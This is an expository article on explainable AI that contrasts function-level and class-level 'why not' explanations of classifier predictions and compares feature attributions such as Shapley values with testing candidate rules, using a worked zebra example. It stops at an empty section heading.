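# Why-not explanations: learning which candidate functions fail to explain a classifier's prediction

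## Classifiers, candidate functions and the two "why not" questions

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an email filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a bank's model sorts loan applications into approve and decline. A training procedure usually fits the classification rule to a large number of labelled examples, instead of engineers writing it by hand. In a modern neural network, the rule is encoded in millions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to explain to people why such a model gave a particular output.

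One way to explain a classifier's output is to propose a simpler rule whose meaning people can state, such as "the animal is striped and has four legs". Such a rule is a candidate function. It returns an answer for every input, so we can compare its answers with the classifier's. The share of matches on a stated set of inputs is the candidate's agreement with the classifier. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which deals with single units inside a neural network, similarly defines the goal of an explanation as a human-interpretable approximation of the function from inputs to the unit's activation. A good approximation covers both the inputs that activate the unit strongly and those that don't. Likewise, a list of words that often appear in spam is a poor explanation of a spam filter if the same words are common in the mail that the filter lets through.

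A more serious example is the neural network in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), which uses 20 inputs to predict death within one month for adults admitted to hospital with a type of brain haemorrhage. The researchers give a language model access to the network and ask it to write a simple model, built from a few kinds of term, that reproduces the network's predictions as closely as possible. They then check the simple model against the network's predictions, without considering whether it is medically plausible. The network may have picked up a relationship that no doctor would expect, and a simple model that left it out would seem more plausible but be wrong. An explanation is called faithful if it matches what the classifier does, whether or not it sounds plausible.

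An explainer is a second, learned model that takes an input, the classifier's output and a candidate function, and accepts or rejects the candidate. In the loan case, the input might be one person's application, the output "decline", and the candidate "income is below £20,000". If the bank's model would have declined the same person with twice the income, the explainer should reject that candidate.

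No standard method does exactly this job, though parts of it exist. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train explainer models to describe a separate target model, which they hold fixed. One task is to predict whether the target would change its answer if a piece of the prompt, such as a hint, were deleted. The correct answer comes from deleting the hint and running the target again. These explainers describe and predict, but they are not given a rule to accept or reject. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, do train a model to give verdicts. Their "explainer" only produces explanations, which are feature attributions rather than functions, and a separate model, the "rejector", scores their quality. If an explanation's score falls below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation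 and the prediction.

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. In Stradiotti and colleagues' loan example, a low income gets a score that counts against approval. Many such lists consist of Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Unlike a candidate function, an attribution can't be run on an input. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a function-based explanation produces a prediction to compare with the model's, while a list of attributions does not in itself provide a way to predict an output. Someone who learns that income scored −0.4 can't tell from that score what the bank would have decided at a slightly higher income.

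### The zebra example

A hypothetical classifier receives three yes/no facts about a picture: whether the animal is striped, whether it has four legs, and whether there is grass. It outputs "zebra" exactly when the animal is striped and has four legs, regardless of the grass. With a real network, nobody would know this rule in advance, but here it is given, so we can check answers against it.

The picture to explain has all three features, and the classifier outputs "zebra". Take four candidate functions:

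- g1: striped AND four-legged
- g2: striped
- g3: grass
- g4: striped OR four-legged

All four candidate functions return "yes" for this picture, so the classifier's one output gives no reason to reject any of them, including the one about grass. Telling them apart requires other inputs, and the nearest ones differ from the picture in a single feature. The table shows the outputs for the original picture and its three one-feature changes, then each function's agreement with the classifier on those four inputs and on all eight possible inputs.

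| Function | Original picture | Stripes removed | Not four-legged | Grass removed | Agreement on these 4 | Agreement on all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | no | no | yes | | |
| g1: striped AND four-legged | yes | no | no | yes | 4/4 | 8/8 |
| g2: striped | yes | no | yes | yes | 3/4 | 6/8 |
| g3: grass | yes | yes | yes | no | 1/4 | 4/8 |
| g4: striped OR four-legged | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2/4 | 4/8 |

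Each mismatch in the table is evidence against a candidate. The candidate g2, "striped", fails on a striped animal without four legs, such as a striped snake, because g2 returns "yes" and the classifier returns "no". A complete why-not explanation for g2 would be that stripes alone do not account for the output, because the classifier does not output "zebra" for a striped animal without four legs.

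An agreement score means little unless the set of inputs is specified. Near the original picture, "striped OR four-legged" agrees with the classifier more often than "grass" does, but over all eight inputs both score 4/8. The 6/8 for "striped" is also less impressive than it looks, because the classifier outputs "zebra" on only two of the eight inputs. A function that always returned "no" would score 6/8 too, even though it is wrong about the picture it is supposed to explain.

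### Two questions in the same words

Someone looking at the zebra picture could ask "why not grass?" or "why not horse?". The two questions sound alike but require different kinds of answers.

Someone who asks "Why not grass?" accepts the classifier's output and wants to know why a proposed function fails to explain it. The answer is a function-level why-not explanation, like the one for g2 above. "Why not horse?" is a question about why the classifier didn't output a different class, and its answer is a class-level why-not explanation.

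Most published work that uses the phrase takes up the class-level question. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, define why-not explanations as ones that help users understand why a specific output was absent, and also call them "contrastive explanations". Two papers from 2026 follow this usage. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) has an algorithm for "why not" explanations that takes a network, an input and another class, and looks for the smallest set of constraints that separates the two classes in the context of that input. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) works in description logic, a family of formal languages for stating which individuals fall under which concepts. One of its examples contrasts the true statement that Bob is a theorist with the statement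 that Bob is an AI expert, which does not follow from what is known. Both papers deal with a rival label that fails to hold, and neither examines what is wrong with a rule that someone has offered as the explanation.

### Fact and foil

The class-level question has a long history in philosophy and psychology. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that the answer changes with the "that". For example, a drought may explain why a famine struck India this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. In the vocabulary that grew out of Lipton's work, what happened is the fact and the alternative is the foil. For a classifier, the fact is the class it predicted and the foil is the class somebody asks about.

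Lipton also proposes that a good answer should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Johnson took steroids and won a race, the steroids explain why Johnson won rather than a runner who took none, but not why Johnson won rather than another runner who also took them.

The psychologist Denis Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, makes the stronger claim that every why-question has an implicit "rather than". On this view, people explain an event by comparing it with a case in which it didn't happen, and whatever the two cases share is treated as background. Hilton's example is the American decision to use the atomic bomb on Japan. Without the war between the two countries, there would have been no bomb. But if the question is why the United States used the bomb rather than conventional means, the war doesn't explain the choice,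 because it is common to both options.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought these ideas to AI researchers. It surveyed over 250 social science publications and put contrast first among the findings that the field had mostly missed. Contrast makes explaining easier because an answer only has to cover the difference between fact and foil, but people often leave the foil unsaid. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but it is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot explains that equally well. Defaulting to "rather than not opening it" doesn't solve the problem. Miller cites Lipton's argument that explaining a fact against its bare negation amounts to listing all of its causes.

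Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how people infer the foil when a "why?" question leaves it unstated. They gave 200 participants 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose the alternative that a person asking "why?" had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Foil choices correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Four language models did the same task. The best model's most common choice matched the human one in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and the worst model's matched in 5. A system that has to guess the foil will sometimes answer a question the user didn't ask, so it is safer to have the user name the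 other class.

Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber do not think all why-questions are contrastive. In their view, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and "plain fact" questions when they are curious about how something fits into the world. They seem to be right about classifiers, since an auditor may want to know what the brain-haemorrhage network computes without having expected a different output. Lipton's claim that many why-questions are contrastive is easier to defend than Hilton's claim that every one is, and it is enough to make class-level questions worth answering.

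### Where the two questions meet

A function that is true of the foil and false of the input can answer both questions. Miller describes an imaginary system that classifies pictures of arthropods, and a user who asks why image J was classified as a spider instead of a beetle, the foil. The answer is that the animal in image J has eight legs, while beetles have six. Suppose "has six legs" is a candidate function for the output "spider". It returns "no" on image J, where the classifier returned "spider", so an explainer should reject it straight away. The same function is true of beetles, so its failure on image J also answers "why not beetle?".

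*Why this and not that?* (2025) formally defines a related idea, drawing in part on Lipton. It involves explaining each side of a contrast, and the definition encourages putting as much content as possible into a formula that the two explanations share. The content left outside that formula is the difference between them.

A candidate function can answer a why-not question only if the classifier depends on it. In Miller's table of arthropods, beetles have two wings and spiders have none, so "has wings" is also true of the foil and false of image J. But if the system only counts legs, an answer about wings is right about the animals and wrong about the classifier. To find out whether the classifier uses wings, someone has to change them and see whether the output changes.

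The overlap is also limited to candidates that give the wrong output on the user's input, which are the easy ones to reject. In the zebra example, g2, g3 and g4 are all true of the picture, so none of them can answer "why not another class?" in this way. They match the classifier on that picture and differ from it only on pictures that nobody has asked about yet.

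## What feature attributions leave undecided

Testing candidate functions requires somebody to supply them and run the classifier on extra inputs. Feature attributions need no candidates, and ready-made software computes them. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, is by far the most widely used explanation method in science (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025, *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*). A why-not explanation is worth the extra work only for questions that attribution scores can't answer.

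### Shapley values for the zebra picture

A Shapley calculation for a classifier treats the features as players and the output as the payoff they share, so it requires a definition of the output when a feature is absent. A common solution is to replace the absent features' values with those of a reference input, called a baseline. For the zebra picture, we use a baseline picture without stripes, four legs or grass, and count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

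Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have their values from the zebra picture and the rest have their baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In other words, start from the baseline, switch the features to their picture values one at a time in random order, and average the change that each feature makes when its turn comes.

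Three features have six possible orders. In each order, exactly one switch turns the output from "no" to "yes".

| Order of switching | Switch that changes AND | Switch that changes OR |
|---|---|---|
| striped, four-legged, grass | four-legged | striped |
| striped, grass, four-legged | four-legged | striped |
| grass, striped, four-legged | four-legged | striped |
| four-legged, striped, grass | striped | four-legged |
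| four-legged, grass, striped | striped | four-legged |
| grass, four-legged, striped | striped | four-legged |

The classifier's rule is "striped AND four-legged", so its scores are 1/2 for striped, 1/2 for four-legged and 0 for grass. The wrong candidate g4, "striped OR four-legged", has the same scores. The scores rule out the other two wrong candidates, since g2 ("striped") would have a nonzero score only for striped and g3 ("grass") only for grass.

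AND and OR tie because of the properties that make Shapley values attractive. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together, and three of them are enough to produce the tie. A feature that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable features get equal scores, and the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Stripes and four legs are interchangeable in both functions, so any method with these three properties assigns scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for both.

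One changed input from the earlier agreement table breaks the tie, because the classifier returns "no" and g4 returns "yes" when the stripes are removed. With this baseline, the Shapley calculation already runs the classifier on that input and the other seven possible inputs, which is enough to write out the whole rule. It then averages the results into three numbers, which no longer show that g4 disagrees with the classifier.

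A different baseline can also give AND and OR different scores. If the baseline is the same picture without the four legs, four-legged scores 1 under AND, while every feature scores 0 under OR because OR returns "yes" on the baseline too. But this score is the difference between the outputs on two inputs that differ in one feature, so computing it amounts to testing a changed input. SHAP usually averages over many baselines drawn from the data. If all eight pictures are equally likely, stripes scores 3/8 under AND and 1/8 under OR. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell in advance which baseline will distinguish the functions that matter.

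Another remedy is to score pairs of features. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) defines an interaction as positive if two criteria are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and negative if they are worth less. Under AND, stripes and four legs are each worth 0 alone and 1 together, so their interaction is positive. Under OR, they are each worth 1 alone and still 1 together, so it is negative, and the sign distinguishes the two functions. But pair scores can also miss interactions. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a majority vote among features, where the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair even though the features interact.

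### Counting the functions that remain

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by the functions it rules out. They start with all the functions the classifier might be, given what the user knows about it. The functions that give the observed output on the input form the set F_predict. Those that would also have received the same explanation form a smaller set, F_explain.

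In the zebra example, there are 256 yes/no functions of three yes/no facts, and 128 of them return "yes" on the picture. Only six of the 128 have the Shapley scores 1/2, 1/2 and 0 with the all-"no" baseline. The scores rule out 122 functions, but AND and OR are both among the six that remain. Running the classifier on an animal with only stripes and on one with only four legs would leave only AND.

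Another of the six functions is "if there is grass, go by the four legs; otherwise, go by the stripes". It depends on grass, but grass scores 0 because its effects cancel out. Adding grass to an animal with only stripes turns "yes" into "no", and adding it to one with only four legs turns "no" into "yes".

Such cases are common among small functions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) checks every yes/no function of four yes/no features. It counts a feature as relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. In 61.75% of the functions, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with misleading scores exist for any number of features.

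A real network could be any of infinitely many functions, so Günther and colleagues draw a random sample of other inputs and compare the output patterns that each set of functions can produce on it, rather than counting the functions. An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which F_explain can produce fewer patterns than F_predict. If it is uninformative, every output pattern that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it, on any finite sample of other inputs a user draws.

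An explanation can rule out some functions without telling a user anything about the outputs on other inputs. For example, a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of splits, has a constant output between splits, so its gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each feature) is zero almost everywhere. Among decision trees, learning that the gradient is zero at some input rules out only those that split exactly there.

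The results cover gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, and inputs that satisfy it usually get the same output as the original input. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different output.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the classifier could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limited slope | the slope is limited and can't change quickly |
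| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer input has a different output |

The negative results all rely on changing the classifier in tiny regions. If the classifier is allowed to be complicated enough, such changes can produce any desired explanation without affecting its outputs on the sample. SHAP uses a wider range of inputs than a gradient does, but its scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the original. A deep enough tree can enclose each sampled point in a region too small to contain any such input. The negative results also hold for any finite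 number of explanations, provided that anchors don't overlap.

By this standard, a single counterexample is no more informative than an arbitrary counterfactual, since it gives the classifier's output on only one other input. But a candidate function returns an output for every input, so one mismatch within the stated set shows that the candidate is wrong on that set, however complicated the classifier is. Accepting a candidate is harder, because matches on a random sample can make high agreement probable but can't exclude a mismatch elsewhere. Günther and colleagues require certainty before ruling out a function and leave a version based on high probability to future research.

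### Reading a score as a test

People often use attributions to decide between two descriptions of a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of inference as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis might be that, near the input in question, the model's output does not change with a feature, and the other that it does. The user must choose between them using only the attribution.

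A test's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case of each rate over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% however often a blind guesser rejects the first hypothesis.

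The main theorem says that no test based on the attribution can beat that total, under the following conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The features take continuous values, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
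- The model could be any of a rich enough class, one that can combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input. Neural networks of reasonable size are a rich enough class for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't cover the zebra example because the features there are only yes or no, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

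A lending example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant on £30,000 an approval score of 0.5. Near £30,000, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline. If that average is also 0.5 in both models, income gets an attribution of 0 in each, and the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help. Changing how one of the models treats people on £200,000 would change the attribution without changing anything near £30,000. The proof generalises this by constructing a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen attribution.

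The proof concerns a worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple models and trained networks. They show that even for a very simple family of one-feature polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested how well attributions identify the helpful direction of change and detect whether a feature matters locally. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

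Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attributions fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The theorem does not apply to testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running the model on enough randomly changed inputs will detect a feature that matters, as long as the output can't change too fast. For example, suppose a model's output changes no faster than its input, and we want to detect an output change of more than 1% when the input moves by up to 5%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so passing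 90% for ten features together takes about 20,000 runs. Testing a specific candidate can take fewer runs, since the candidate shows which inputs are worth trying.

### Where scores are enough

The strongest practical argument for attributions is that they need no library of candidate functions. A why-not explainer can reject only the candidates it receives, and if nobody has thought of the right rule, rejecting all of them leaves the user with no explanation. An attribution is available for any input and can suggest which features to build candidates from.

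Attributions can also be quick to compute. A gradient takes a single backward pass through a network. Exact Shapley values generally need 2^d evaluations for d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. However, TreeSHAP computes exact values for collections of decision trees in polynomial time, and for other models software can estimate the values by sampling random feature orders.

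For simple models, the scores may be all a user needs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete and linear and give zero to features the model ignores. They show that for a smooth model, any such score equals the model's slope for that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. A linear model has no curvature and no remainder. If the bank's model is linear, someone who knows income's score of −0.4 and its distance from the baseline can calculate the effect of earning slightly more.

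Attributions can also show whether a model uses a feature at all, if the user computes them carefully. Users often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a function for which this practice discards a feature that affects the output. The function's inputs lie on a ring, and the feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point of the ring. This happens because SHAP also runs the function on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average does justify discarding the feature if the user shuffles each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values.

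Günther and colleagues also hold that uninformative explanations can be useful. In exploring data or debugging code, a misleading score may do little more than waste some time. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses postcodes at all could reasonably start with SHAP values on shuffled data. But if the bank says that its model declines people who have "income below £20,000 and no guarantor", the auditor needs to test that rule, because the scores may not show whether the two conditions work together or separately.

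### Faithful to the classifier, wrong about the data

Even a function that passes every test explains only the classifier. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained neural networks to predict numerical quantities, then fitted a simpler linear model, called a surrogate, to imitate each network's predictions. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. It accounted for only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but missed what made the network more accurate than the directly trained linear model.

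In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the top 10%. But it predicted house prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the top 10%, so its fidelity did not show which model to trust. A high overall match can therefore hide the cases that matter most, which is a reason to examine the inputs on which a candidate fails as well as its agreement score.

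*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that affects both attributions and candidate functions. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure also varies with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Many attribution methods, including Shapley values, will then give age a non-zero score, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease. A candidate function that matches the model exactly would also include age, so rejecting unfaithful candidates doesn't prevent this mistake.

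Mohseni and colleagues observe that developers commonly use feature attributions for both "why" and "why not" questions. The table separates the questions that can be answered with attributions from those that require testing a function.

| Question | Feature attribution | Candidate function tested on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each feature move the output from the baseline? | Yes | No, a rule doesn't divide the credit |
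| Does the classifier use this feature at all? | Yes, with SHAP values averaged over shuffled data | A changed input can show that it does, but not that it doesn't |
| What would the output be on another input? | Only if the classifier is close to linear | Yes, as reliably as the candidate agrees with the classifier on such inputs |
| Do two features combine by AND or by OR? | Depends on the baseline | Yes, one changed input can separate them |
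| Why does this proposed rule fail? | Sometimes; with the all-"no" baseline, the scores expose g2 and g3 but not g4 | Yes, with a mismatched input as evidence |
| Why not another class? | Only with scores computed relative to that class | Only if the rule is true of the foil and false of the input, and the classifier depends on it |
| Does the pattern hold in the world? | No | No |

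## Choosing candidate functions and labelling the ones that fail

An explainer learns to reject candidate functions by training on examples of functions that fail, so someone has to assemble a library of candidates and work out which ones don't account for the classifier's output. Much of the relevant research is about single neurons rather than whole classifiers, but its methods carry over because a classifier's score for a class, like a neuron's activation, is a number that a network computes from the input.

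### Four kinds of library

The simplest library is a list of single concepts, such as "grass" or "striped". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) use about 1,100 concepts that people marked in photographs of scenes. For each neuron, they find the parts of the images where it is most active and score each concept by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the concept and the activity overlap divided by the total area they cover. For unit 106 of a network that recognises scenes, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05.

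Marking concepts by hand is slow. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, instead describe each concept in words and use CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to measure how well a picture matches the description. This let them try 2,020 words from annotators' notes on a large image collection. They picked 40 classes with a known misleading feature, such as a door in pictures of doormats. For 36 of them, the method ranked that feature among its top 50 concepts.

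A single concept can't express a combination, and unit 106 responds to many kinds of sports fields. Mu and Andreas search for combinations by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they use beam search. They keep the ten best formulas, extend each with one more concept, keep the ten best results, and repeat. With up to three concepts, the best formula for unit 106 has an IoU of 0.12. With up to ten, the IoU rises to 0.17, and the formula includes tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields.

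Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find a formula with the highest IoU. On three networks, beam search returned a different formula from this search for between 9% and 39% of neurons, although the average difference in IoU was less than 0.01.

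A second neural network can also learn the formulas. In *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues feed a classifier's outputs for all classes into this network and remove connections until each of its units has only a few inputs. They can then write out a truth table for each unit and combine the tables into a formula. If a classifier recognises digits and also predicts whether they are even, the formula for "even" might be "0 or 2 or 4 or 6 or 8". They train the two networks together, which can change the classifier, so the method is suitable for explaining a finished classifier only if its weights stay fixed.

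A formula can only use the concepts on the list. One neuron in Mu and Andreas's study gets the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They interpret the neuron as a detector of vertical rails, a concept that isn't on the list. Their formulas also can't express spatial relations, such as one object being above another.

Short programs can add numerical thresholds, arithmetic and if-then-else conditions. To explain a prediction for an input x, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, make many random variations of x, run the classifier on them, and look for the program

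p̂ = arg min [ L(f, p, Z, Πₓ) + Ω(p) ]

Here f is the classifier, p is a program and Z is the set of variations. The loss L measures the mismatches between f and p on Z, with weights Πₓ that count variations similar to x more heavily. Ω penalizes complexity. In the prototype, Ω is zero for programs with fewer than eight nodes (operators, features and constants) and infinite for longer ones. The search edits a program at random. Early on, it sometimes keeps an edit that makes the program worse, to avoid getting stuck.

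One of their test classifiers was a decision tree that predicts hospital readmission. The program for one patient was almost correct, but it assumed that the patient was alive, while the tree makes no such assumption. The language also has no loops or variables, so it can't express a rule that repeats a step for every word in a text. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) avoids this limit by having a language model write Python. The programs imitate attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much each word draws on the others. The researchers needed fewer than 4,000 candidates, costing about $150, to get one program for each of 1,664 heads.

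Sentences in ordinary language can describe almost anything. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a language model with tools for generating and editing pictures and running an image classifier on them. In one case, SAIA proposed that a classifier responds to teddy bears in "educational settings". It generated pictures of teddy bears with and without such settings and compared the classifier's scores. Pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis to "child interaction".

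The drawback of a sentence is that someone must interpret it before running it on an input. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Before testing a sentence, they fix the set of phrases it covers. SAIA also has trouble with some combinations of attributes. On ten detectors built to depend on two attributes, it found both in four of the five AND cases but only one of the five OR cases, probably because it stops after finding one attribute that works.

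Language models can easily produce candidates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives several models descriptions of four puzzling language-model behaviours, without their causes, and asks for five hypotheses about each. The lists usually included the true cause. Choosing the right hypothesis from such a list is harder and requires tests.

### When no candidate is right

Ranking a library always produces a winner, even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose the zebra library contains only g2 ("striped"), g3 ("grass") and g4 ("striped OR four-legged"). Then g2 wins, even though it does no better over all eight inputs than always answering "no".

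Piratla and colleagues show that wrong concepts can even appear to fit perfectly. To illustrate their result with numbers, suppose a model's output is a quantity u, and the library contains two concepts that mostly measure an unrelated quantity v. The first concept is 0.02u + 0.98v, and the second is 0.01u + 0.99v. A standard linear fit gives them weights of 99 and −98, because

99(0.02u + 0.98v) − 98(0.01u + 0.99v) = u

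The fit works only by cancelling out v and magnifying the trace of u, so the large weights are weak evidence that both concepts are very important. Piratla and colleagues' method accounts for the uncertainty in measuring each concept, and it gives both scores near zero.

Adding more concepts doesn't reliably solve the problem. If only one concept in a library is relevant, the standard method's chance of ranking it first falls exponentially with the number of irrelevant concepts. Explanations also became much less useful to people beyond 32 concepts in the user studies reported in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

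The library should therefore answer "none of these" when every candidate fails a fixed test, rather than choose the best of them. By contrast, if none of SAIA's hypotheses passes within ten rounds, it returns the one that came closest. The pass mark also needs to be high enough to reject poor explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin treat neurons with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable, but by that standard "bullring", at 0.05, would pass as an explanation of unit 106. A candidate should at least do clearly better than a function that always gives the same answer.

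Many methods have no such outcome. *MCCE* (2024) points out that methods that estimate the causal effects of concepts usually assume that the data record every relevant concept. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) suggests that the library may be missing a concept if every concept in it matches the input poorly or if the ranking is unstable.

Once a gap is apparent, a language model or a user can suggest new candidates. The system in *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) tries to work out the rules behind invented words. When its observations have eliminated every rule in the library for a word, a language model suggests up to five more. A script checks these against all past observations and then tests the remaining rules on four new cases. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a system that asks the user instead. If it can't explain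 why an action failed, it shows the user the failed situation next to one where the action works, and asks for a concept that is present only in the second. In the zebra example, a user who saw a striped snake next to a zebra could supply the missing concept "four-legged".

### Labelling a candidate as failing

The test that takes the least computation is to run the candidate on the user's own input, where a mismatch is enough to reject it. Candidates that pass, as g2, g3 and g4 do on the zebra picture, need tests on other inputs.

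Nearby inputs are most useful where the classifier's output changes. In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) use a network that decides whether a simulated car should stop or go, based on the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it. They vary the distance from 0 to 100 metres in one-metre steps and keep the endpoints and the points on either side of each change in output. At a red light, the network outputs "stop" at 59 metres and "go" at 60. The candidate "stop at a red light if it is less than 50 metres away" matches the network at 91 of the 101 distances, but a single test at 59 metres shows that it is wrong.

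A candidate can also match the classifier only because two concepts always occur together in the data. Piratla and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of cars and planes with a letter pasted in the corner. In one version, every car had a U and every plane had a Z. On new pictures made the same way, "has a U" and "shows a car" always return the same answer, so testing more of these pictures cannot show which one the classifier uses. Replacing the U on a car with a Z can distinguish the two candidates. If the output is still "car", the candidate "has a U" fails.

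If nobody has tried the combination of features that would separate two candidates, the right label is "untested". La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU without that implication. Telling the two formulas apart would require a new or edited picture.

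Some interventions change the network's internal state instead of the input. Huang and colleagues use prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with its value from a prompt with a different year should change the network's answer to match. They tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and found no evidence that the neurons played the roles described. A neuron can be active whenever a year appears without the network using it to work out the next year.

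Hayes and colleagues replace whole attention heads with their programs and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs of the wrong type made this measure more than 1,000% worse, so the test does detect bad candidates. But a wrong program can still pass if the model hardly needs the head it replaces. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them with their programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. It is therefore worth comparing each replacement with a deletion.

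### How the test inputs affect the label

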